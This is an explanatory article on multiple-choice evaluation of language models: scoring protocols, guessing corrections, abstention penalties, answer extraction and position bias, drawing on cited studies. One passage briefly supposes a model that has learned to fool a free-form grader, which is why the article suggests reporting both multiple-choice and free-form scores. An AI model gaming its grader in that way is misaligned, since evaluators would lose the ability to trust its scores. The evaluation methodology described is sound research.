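# Forced-choice question answering in language model evaluation, and how its results differ from free-form answers

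## What forced-choice testing is, and why it is used

In forced-choice testing, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) must answer each question by picking one answer from a short list, and may not decline. The format is the same as a multiple-choice exam, and it is a standard way to measure what language models know. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) report in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, and 79% of those on the company Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Researchers also use forced choice for questions with no right answer, such as which of two outcomes a model prefers.

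The alternative to forced choice is a free-form answer, which the model writes without seeing any options. The same model can give different results on the same question in the two formats, and smaller changes in the test conditions can also change the results. These conditions, called the protocol, are what the model sees, how it may reply, and how the tester scores the reply.

### Three constraints, often imposed together

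A typical multiple-choice test gives the model a fixed set of options and doesn't let it abstain, so a model with no idea of the answer has to guess. Often the model must also give the letter of its answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. Only the first two constraints are part of the definition of a forced choice. Testers add the third largely because a single letter takes little compute to generate and is easy to read.

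A tester can remove each constraint separately. For example, a tester can let the model reason at length but still require one of four letters as the answer, or add "I don't know" to the options but still require a letter alone. A tester can also remove the options but still require a one-phrase answer, without letting the model reason or decline to answer.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, separated two of the constraints by varying whether the options appeared at all and whether the model could reason before or after seeing them. They tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring). In one set-up, the model first reasons freely about the question without the options, then sees them and must reply with a single letter, so its reasoning cannot draw on the options.

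Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which are trained to write long step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) before they answer, complicate such comparisons. Raman and colleagues had to leave them out of every set-up that required a bare letter, because they always write their reasoning first. A bare-letter result therefore comes from a model, or a mode of a model, that can answer without reasoning.

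### One question under six protocols

Balepur and colleagues include this school science question: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The options are (A) fuel, (B) energy, (C) matter and (D) electricity, and the correct answer is B. The other three are distractors, wrong options that a question writer makes plausible to someone who misunderstands the topic. Guessing at random among k options gives an accuracy of 1/k on average, called the chance level, which is 25% here.

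| Protocol | What the model sees | What it may reply | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | The question and four lettered options | One letter | Whether the letter is B |
| Cloze reading | The question alone | Nothing; the tester reads off probabilities | Whether "energy" is the most probable of the four option texts |
| Reasoning, then a letter | The question, four options and an instruction to think first | Any text that ends in a letter | The final letter |
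| No options, answer matching | The question alone | Any text | Whether a second model finds that the reply means "energy" |
| Options plus "I don't know" | The question, four options and (E) "I don't know" | One of five letters | Right, wrong and declined replies, each counted separately |
| Stated penalty for errors | The same five options and a rule, such as +1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for E | One of five letters | The total of points |

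In the letter-only protocol, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a method called first-token reading, the tester compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. This yields an answer even when the model would have started a free-form response with a different word. A letter can also win for reasons unrelated to the question, because some models tend to pick a particular letter or place in the list, which testers call position bias.

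In cloze reading, the tester gives the model the question without the list of options, computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the answer. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so long options are at a disadvantage. Testers usually correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) says the method was introduced in the 2020 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3, because choosing a letter is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text. The method does not work for an option like "none of the above", which makes sense only beside the others.

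Scores depend heavily on which of these two readings is used. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of 22 models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the average was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze reading. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the average was 34.4% by letter, not far above the 25% expected by chance, and 70.8% by cloze reading.

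When the model is allowed to reason first, it can note that heat is thermal energy and light is electromagnetic energy before it chooses B. A program then has to find the B in the text. Raman and colleagues told their models to put the final answer in a marked box so that a program could find it. The score depends only on the letter, so even a nonsensical explanation gets full marks if it ends in B.

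Without options, the reply might be "energy", or "they are all forms of energy", or a paragraph on physics. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend grading such replies by answer matching, in which a second model receives the reference answer and decides whether the reply means the same thing. A judge model gets no reference answer and has to work out for itself whether the reply is correct, which is usually harder. Many exam questions also don't make sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, they lost more than half of their set.

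When "I don't know" is one of the options, the tester needs to report both coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and accuracy on those questions. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 54 right has 60% coverage and 90% accuracy. Plain accuracy scoring gives zero for declining and zero for a wrong answer. Under the penalty protocol, a wrong answer scores lower than declining, and the tester tells the model this. With the rule in the table, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being right exceeds one half, which is the rule's confidence threshold. Teachers call this scheme negative marking. Balepur and colleagues note that it is rare in exams for people because it may make students anxious, but they see no harm in putting language models under stress.

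### A forced choice without a right answer

Some forced-choice questions have no answer key. For example, a tester might ask a model "Which outcome would you prefer, A or B?", where A is a new library for a small town and B is a new playground. The model must reply with one letter, and the tester records only that pick and perhaps a second one with the two outcomes swapped. If the picks split evenly between the library and the playground over many such trials, the model may be indifferent, or it may choose "A" every time, regardless of which outcome is listed there.

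A tester can lift the same constraints here by offering a neutral option such as "equal" or "it depends" instead of "I don't know", by letting the model reason before it picks, or by asking for a free-form answer about libraries and playgrounds, which someone then has to classify. Researchers also distinguish stated preferences (what a model says it values in the abstract) from revealed preferences (what it chooses in a described situation).

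Some questions fall between the two kinds. Balepur and colleagues reproduce one from a test of common sense, in which Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the model must say whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The answer key has "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found another one more plausible, so a model that agrees with them is marked wrong. In the research that Balepur and colleagues cite, raters found another option more plausible than the official answer for more than a fifth of such questions.

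### From a Kansas reading test to MMLU

The American educator Frederick Kelly devised the format for schoolchildren. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace it to his concerns that teachers' marks were unreliable, the subject of his dissertation, and that tests took too long to give and score. In his Kansas Silent Reading Test, which historians date variously between 1914 and 1916, pupils selected an answer instead of writing one. One of the first items asked them to draw a line around the name of the fruit with the thinner peel, apples or oranges. The United States Army soon adopted the format for its Army Alpha test of 1917, which consisted mostly of multiple-choice items. The army's testing programme had examined some 1.7 million men by the end of the First World War. Machine scoring later made mass use possible in schools and college admissions.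 Chandak and colleagues report that Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

Computer scientists adopted the format for the same reasons Kelly did. MCTest (2013) paired 660 children's stories with four-option questions, which avoided the ambiguity of free text. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (2018), used real science questions from school exams. MMLU (2020) has 15,908 questions, some from professional exams such as the American medical licensing test. For some years, testers mostly scored each option separately. Balepur and colleagues credit Robinson and Wingate with showing in 2023 that putting the question and all its options in one prompt was easy to score and closer to how people take tests, and the practice spread quickly.

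Lee and colleagues (2026) still call multiple choice a de facto standard, and all eight of the common benchmarks they use, including ARC and MMLU, have that format. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which are harder, are also multiple choice. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SimpleQA and BrowseComp use short answers instead, and their question writers were asked for questions with a single, indisputable answer. Humanity's Last Exam has both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH require a number or an expression that a program can check, and HumanEval tests programming by running the code that the model writes.

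### Why testers choose it

Forced-choice testing is used mainly because it is easy to grade. A program compares two letters, which costs almost nothing and leaves nothing to dispute. Even Chandak and colleagues, who want to replace the format, grant that it is fast, objective and easy to automate. Free text needs either a human expert, who is slow and expensive, or a second model, which makes errors of its own and may be withdrawn by its owner. A few years ago, easy grading was nearly enough to justify the format, because the models then available were poor graders. The advantage is less clear now. Chandak and colleagues find that recent models, even small ones, match replies to reference answers about as reliably as two people agree with each other. They also find that testing 17 models this way cost no more than multiple choice, since the models wrote longer replies when they had options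 to consider. Multiple choice therefore clearly saves money when the model answers with only a letter, but may not when the model can reason first. Chandak and colleagues still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-form ones, because a model that has learned to fool the grader would stand out.

Users of the format also value the shared answer key, which makes scores comparable if the rest of the protocol is the same too. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on the harder part of ARC for two models from Meta. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze reading, Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B were nearly tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta's own figures, from letter choice, were 67.6% and 78.6%.

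Forced choice also works on base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and may respond to a question by writing more questions. Gu and colleagues point out that tasks such as mathematics and programming give little useful signal for small base models or early in training, when a developer most wants to know whether it is going well. Multiple choice gives a better signal in these cases, provided the method of reading the answer suits the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, therefore scores base models by both letter and cloze reading and keeps the better result.

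Requiring a single letter as the answer also makes the model commit to one option. In free text, a model can name two candidates, or be vague enough that a lenient grader accepts the reply. Chandak and colleagues mention this risk but did not test for it. When asked about values, a model can reply that both sides have a point, which a researcher cannot count as a choice for either side.

The constraint may itself produce part of the result. The options can give away information about the answer. A small model that Chandak and colleagues trained to pick MMLU answers from the options alone, without seeing the questions, reached 39% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. This is called option-only accuracy. A model that cannot decline has to guess when it doesn't know the answer, and its correct guesses are counted as knowledge. A model that cannot reason first may miss a question it would have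 solved with three lines of working, and one with no preference between libraries and playgrounds will still be recorded as preferring one of them. Multiple choice can also lower scores, as it did in several studies cited by Raman and colleagues. Measuring how large these effects are, and for which questions, requires experiments that change one constraint at a time.

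## What the arithmetic of scoring implies

A tester can estimate how much of a model's forced-choice score reflects knowledge by making an assumption about how the model guesses. The tester can also choose scoring rules that deduct points for poor guesses. Educational testers developed both methods for people long before anyone gave exams to language models.

### Correcting a score for guessing

The simplest assumption is that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If it knows a share p of the answers, it gets all of those right and one in k of the rest, so its expected accuracy a is

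a = p + (1 − p)/k

which rearranges to

p = (ka − 1)/(k − 1)

A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions therefore answers (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 60% of them correctly without guessing. It guesses on the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right. On average, the formula also works for a model that picks "A" whenever it would otherwise guess at random, as long as the correct answers to those questions are spread evenly over the letters.

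The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/198), or about 3.3 percentage points. The correction multiplies any error in a by k/(k − 1), which is 4/3 here, so the standard error of p is about 4.3 points. The 95% interval for the share of questions the model knows is therefore about 51% to 69%.

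Educational testers call this the correction for guessing, or formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices. On a 50-question test with five options per question, a student with 25 right answers, 12 wrong and 13 blank scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The reasoning is that 12 wrong answers suggest about 15 blind guesses, 3 of which were right, so the formula subtracts those 3 points.

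If nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones, as Frary points out, so everyone keeps the same rank. Correcting a leaderboard on which every model answers every question would change the numbers but not the order. The correction matters more when comparing tests with different numbers of options. An accuracy of 70% means the model knows 60% of the answers if there are four options, and about 67% if there are ten.

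All this assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (2023), a review of scoring methods, critics have objected to this assumption since a version of the formula for true-or-false questions appeared in 1920. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question but can't choose between the other two. It will get 50% right, and the formula will count it as knowing a third of the answers, although it knows none outright. Frary therefore warns against reading a corrected score as an estimate of the score on a fill-in-the-blank test. People can also recognise an answer they could not have produced, such as the spelling of a difficult word, and theory can't predict how often this happens.

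False beliefs cause an error in the other direction. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose it every time and do worse than someone who guesses. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that misinformation always lowers the expected score below that of complete ignorance. If a model has learned the right answer to 60 of 100 four-option questions and a wrong option for 20, and guesses on the remaining 20, its expected score is 65, from which the formula gives an estimate of only 53 known answers.

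A model may also be able to infer the answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues' options-only model scored 39% on MMLU, which the formula would convert to knowing 19% of the answers. A corrected score is therefore best read as accuracy on a scale where chance is zero. It measures the share of known answers only if the know-or-guess assumption is roughly true of that test.

### How abstaining can reverse a ranking

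Suppose model X knows 60 of the answers on a test of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of them right. Model Y knows 65 answers and declines the other 35 questions.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number right | 70 | 65 |
| Number right, minus 1/3 per error | 60 | 65 |
| Number right, minus 1 per error | 40 | 65 |
| Number right if both must answer everything | 70 | about 74 |

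X has higher plain accuracy than Y, although it can answer fewer questions without guessing. With a penalty of 1/3 per error, X's 30 wrong guesses cancel its 10 correct ones, and each model's score equals the number of questions it can answer without guessing. Any penalty above 1/6 puts Y ahead. X's score also depends more on luck, since the number of correct guesses out of 40 has a standard deviation of about 2.7.

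The last row favours forced choice. If Y also has to guess, it gets about 9 more answers right and comes out ahead on plain accuracy. The ranking is wrong when the test lets models abstain but penalises errors too little or, like plain accuracy, not at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Kalai and colleagues with observing that tests scored only on accuracy reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

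### When an answer is worth the risk

Now suppose that a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. This is more than zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

so L/(1 + L) is the confidence threshold. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

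The correction for guessing uses a much smaller penalty. With four options it subtracts 1/3 of a point per error, which puts the threshold at 1/4, the chance level. In general, with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) gives a threshold of 1/k. A blind guess then leaves the expected score unchanged, and any better guess raises it. In Frary's example, a student can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions. By guessing among the remaining three, the student can expect 5 right and 10 wrong answers, a gain of 1⅔ points. Testers used to tell students not to guess at all under formula scoring, until the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that those who ignored the instruction would outscore equally able students who obeyed it. A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is fairly sure needs a larger penalty than this one.

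The threshold rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine could refuse to classify a doubtful case and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for refusing, which is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with this way of penalizing abstention. Raising the threshold prevents some errors but also makes the machine reject more cases it would have classified correctly.

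The rule gives the best result only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each answer in a group, but only 60% of them are right. At a threshold of 0.75, it will give all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

A tester can get the same threshold without subtracting anything. In the version that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores t. Answering then has an expected score of p, so it pays when p exceeds t. Moon gives the conversion as R = t + (1 − t)U, where U is the average score per question under the penalty rule and R the average under the rule that gives credit for declining. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use another version, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. This is the penalty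 rule multiplied by 1 − t. Here are the three rules at a threshold of 0.75, with the average scores per question of models X and Y:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.65 |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.16 |

The models always rank in the same order, but their scores look very different. X's 0.70 under the second rule is lower than the 0.75 a model would get by declining every question, though it might look respectable on its own. Terven and colleagues show that under their rule the average score equals coverage multiplied by the difference between accuracy on the answered questions and the threshold t. A model therefore does better than declining everything only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the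 threshold. X answers every question, and its 70% accuracy is 5 points below the threshold.

### The case for forcing an answer

When a test lets a model abstain, the score depends on how readily the model risks a wrong answer as well as on what it knows. A tester who only wants to measure knowledge therefore has a good reason to require an answer to every question. The most exact form of this argument comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from background noise.

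A listener hears bursts of noise, half of which contain a faint tone, and has to say after each one whether there was a tone. The theory treats the listener's impression on each trial as a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for noise alone and d′ (pronounced "d prime") when there is a tone, so d′ measures the listener's sensitivity. The listener says "yes" when the impression exceeds a criterion. If d′ is 1 and the criterion is halfway between the two means, the listener is right 69% of the time. A cautious listener with the same d′ who sets the criterion at 2 is right only 57% of the time, because he misses most of the tones.

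In a two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears two bursts, one of which contains the tone, and has to say which. There is no longer any need to decide how strong an impression deserves a "yes", because the listener only compares two impressions and picks the stronger. The difference between them has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d′ = 1 this is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76, for the cautious listener and the bold one alike. A language model that hesitates to call any statement true could in the same way still show what it knows when asked which of two statements is true. Some of the utility models that researchers fit to choices between outcomes use the same comparison of two noisy quantities.

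The formula assumes that both distributions are normal with the same spread, that the two impressions are independent, and that the listener has no preference for either position. The last assumption matters especially for language models because they have a position bias. If the listener in the example adds 1 to the strength of whichever sound comes first, he is right 92% of the time when the tone comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, an average of 71% instead of 76%. Forced choice removes the effect of caution, but the tester still has to vary the order of the options to detect a position bias.

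The theory also conflicts with the know-or-guess model. A listener who is right 76% of the time with two bursts to choose from would be right about 55% of the time with four. The correction for guessing estimates that the listener knows 52% of the answers in the first case and 40% in the second, although the listener's hearing hasn't changed. If knowledge comes in degrees, the correction doesn't put tests with different numbers of options on a common scale.

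Human exams provide some evidence that caution distorts scores. Dutch medical schools used to give a progress test that penalized errors but let students choose a question mark instead of an answer, for zero points. They replaced it with a computer-adaptive test, which adjusts the difficulty to the student and doesn't allow blanks. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both. Among first-year students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered did better on the new one, by 0.47 standard deviations for each standard deviation of question-mark use. The effect fell to 0.22 by the fifth year. A likely explanation is that cautious students had partial knowledge for which the old test gave them no credit. However, the two tests also differed in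 other ways, and the effect varied between groups of students and was reversed for some in the fifth year.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether students lose points by leaving questions blank. In a 1977 experiment by Frary and colleagues, students later answered the questions they had omitted and were correct more often than chance. Angoff and Schrader found no such advantage in large samples in 1984, but a reanalysis two years later found one in part of their data. Frary's summary is that formula scoring generally does little good and little harm.

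Ravesloot and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, describe the decision whether to allow "don't know" as a choice between bias and random error. Allowing it biases scores against cautious students, and forbidding it adds noise from lucky guesses. Adding more questions reduces the noise but not the bias. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (2017) lists similar reasons for counting only right answers, among them that students get credit for partial knowledge. These are good reasons to force an answer when the purpose is to measure knowledge, including knowledge a student or model isn't confident enough to use.

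### Forced and free report in human memory

A user who can't check a model's answers also needs to know how far to trust the ones it chooses to give. Psychologists faced the same issue with eyewitnesses. Laboratory studies had found that people remember more when they pick from options than when they recall freely, but researchers studying witnesses recommended free recall as more trustworthy. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how they resolved this conflict in earlier experiments by varying the options and the right to decline separately. Seeing options increased the number of correct answers. Free recall was more trustworthy only because people could decline to answer, and when people who saw options could also decline, their answers were about as accurate as those from free recall.

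Their 1996 paper examines how people use this right. In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test, either writing their own answers or choosing from five options. They had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be correct. Then they retook the test and could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and an error cost either one shekel or ten.

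| Result | Own answers | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Forced: share of all questions right | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| Free, penalty 1: share of given answers right | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Free, penalty 1: share of all questions right | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Free, penalty 10: share of given answers right | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Free, penalty 10: share of all questions right | 38.5% | 43.6% |

Declining to answer some questions made the remaining answers much more reliable but lost some correct ones. Among students writing their own answers, the heavier penalty appears to have caused no further loss of correct answers, but the students who faced it had started with more of them. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference, the heavier penalty reduced the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%, averaged over the two formats.

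Correcting the 63.5% score on the five-option test for guessing lowers it to 54.4%. Students who wrote their own answers to the same questions scored 46.7%, so the corrected score still overstates what students could produce by nearly 8 points.

The students' choices came close to the threshold rule. L/(1 + L) is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the students' thresholds from which questions they answered and which they skipped, and the averages were 0.61 and 0.84. The students therefore raised their thresholds when the penalty was higher, but by less than the rule requires. A single threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions.

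The second experiment shows that a forced score can hide differences in how well people judge their own answers. Thirty students answered 90 questions without options, again both with and without the right to decline, and with a penalty equal to the reward. Some questions were deceptive, such as the one about Australia's capital, and tended to produce confident errors. When forced to answer, the students got 11.8% of the deceptive questions right. Koriat and Goldsmith compared these with a set of ordinary and very difficult questions that had almost the same forced score, 11.2%. When the students could decline, 63% of the answers they gave to the comparison set were right, compared with 21% for the deceptive questions. They relied on their confidence as much for the deceptive questions as for ordinary ones, even though it was almost no help in telling which of their answers to the deceptive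 questions were right.

Forced and free report therefore measure different quantities. Accuracy on forced answers is how often a person's best answer is right. Accuracy on free answers also depends on whether the person can tell good answers from bad ones, which Koriat and Goldsmith call monitoring, and on how sure the person wants to be before answering. They argue that signal detection theory, as researchers usually apply it to forced memory tests, can't separate monitoring from memory because d′ covers both.

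A tester can still recover much of this from a forced test by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. Koriat and Goldsmith used such ratings to calculate, for every possible confidence threshold, how many correct answers a student would give and what share of the given answers would be right. The trade-off between the two could differ greatly between students with similar forced scores. In one comparison, the student who could give more correct answers could be fairly accurate while withholding few of them, but would have to withhold many to become slightly more accurate. They suggest that one might prefer the other student, who remembered less, as a key witness in a capital trial, where accuracy matters so much.

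## How a model's choice is read, and how option order affects it

Before scoring an answer, a tester has to determine which option the model chose. The tester can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the option texts, or look for a letter in what the model writes. These methods can give different results for the same question, and even a single method can give different results when the options are reordered.

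### Reading the first token

First-token reading uses only the probabilities of the option letters, which testers often rescale to add up to one. Other tokens can hold nearly all of the probability. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9, "A" 0.003, "B" 0.001 and the other letters almost none, rescaling gives A about 75%, even though the model would most likely have started its answer with "Sure".

This method suits base models, whose free text is often impossible to interpret as an answer. Chat models can write an answer, but they may begin with a pleasantry or a refusal. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the first token and the written reply disagree. It tested six chat models on 414 survey questions about public issues and on the MMLU questions. The two readings differed on 66.2% of the survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters)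 and on 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same group, added Google's Gemma 7B, shown in the first row below. The prompt for these MMLU results included an instruction to give only a single letter.

| Model | Readings disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
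| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Gemma ranks last when its choice is read from the first token, but it beats both of the smaller Llama 2 models when the choice is read from the text. The reading method hardly affects accuracy for models that reliably start their answers with a letter, such as Mixtral.

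First-token answers were also more sensitive than written answers to changes in the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer that read "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C on about 85% of the survey questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly. In the second paper, Wang and colleagues added typos, swapped words and shuffled the options. The written answers changed less than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral, for which both changed about equally. Adding three options such as "I don't know" changed the first-token answer on nearly 70% of questions in the most affected case.

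Some of the stability of the written answers probably comes from refusals, because a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so its written replies showed no letter bias on that subject.

Newer models can still fail in this way. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted multiple-choice question correctly after reading a short note. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable first token for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was a letter. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, yet the scoring program still returned a forecast.

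Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at telling successful readers from unsuccessful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. They recommend adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them, and treating a median total below one half as a warning. But a low total doesn't always make the result useless. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability below one ten-millionth, and comparing the two still separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones better than chance.

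### Reading the probability of each option's text

Cloze reading avoids letters, but the tester has to decide how to compare texts of different lengths. Suppose the question is "What is the main cause of the tides?", and a model gives three options these invented probabilities:

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Log probability per token | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio of the two probabilities |
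|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wind | 1 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.002 | 20 |
| the rotation of the Earth | 5 | 0.008 | −0.97 | 0.0001 | 80 |
| the Moon's gravity | 4 | 0.01 | −1.15 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

The raw probability favours "wind", which is short. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens favours "the rotation of the Earth", because the last few words of a stock phrase are easy to predict once it has begun. The ratio in the last column measures how much the question raises the probability of each text, and it favours the correct answer here. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information.

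Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer. This model might give "the Moon" a probability of 0.3 and "the gravitational pull of the Moon" 0.1. The listed wording still gets only 0.01, a lower raw probability than "wind", even though the right answer has over 40% of the probability across its wordings. Guo and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues with describing in 2021 how common phrasings take probability from other wordings. The ratio helps because it discounts texts that are probable after any question, but it can't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

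The best rule depends on the benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on 15 base models. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, and the ratio was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Their OLMES standard therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark. This lowers scores by at most about one percentage point compared with picking the best rule for each model afterwards, and it stops developers from choosing whichever rule gives their own model the highest score. None of the rules measures whether the model would have written the chosen answer itself.

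### Finding the letter in written text

The third method is to let the model write and then find its choice in the text. It is the only method that works when a model reasons before it answers. The simplest version, string matching, searches for phrases such as "The answer is C", but models phrase their answers in many ways. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues found that string matching correctly identified the model's choice in only 55% of survey replies, compared with 99% for a model they trained on hand-labelled replies.

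Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared these methods with human readers. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected subset of MMLU, and four people read 1,000 of the replies to decide which option the model had meant. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, first-token reading had a kappa of 94.1 with the human readers, pattern search 97.9, and xFinder, a model trained to extract answers, 98.4. Without a required format, first-token reading fell to 74.7. When the models reasoned first, pattern search fell to 84.3 and the better version of xFinder to 89.7, while the human readers' kappa with each other was still 97.0.

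A tester has to choose between replies that are easy to read and replies in which the model can reason, and a poor extraction method can hide the benefit of reasoning. When pattern search extracted the answers, average accuracy was 57.7% with a required format and 57.6% with reasoning, but the search found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies. When xFinder extracted them, accuracy was 58.0% with the required format and 60.3% with reasoning. The difference was larger in science and mathematics, where accuracy was 43.6% with the required format and 47.2% with reasoning, and absent in the humanities.

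Extraction models also make mistakes. In one reply, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as invalid, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. When replies were deliberately written to choose no option, it still assigned a letter on up to 58.9% of the MMLU questions. About two thirds of those letters were correct, so the tested model would have received credit for answers it never gave.

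### Letter bias and position bias

A method can read the choice correctly and still record a preference for a letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment they moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The accuracy of four of the models was:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
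|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

When the correct answer to every question is placed at option A, Llama 30B scores higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models differ in which option they favor, even within a family trained on the same data.

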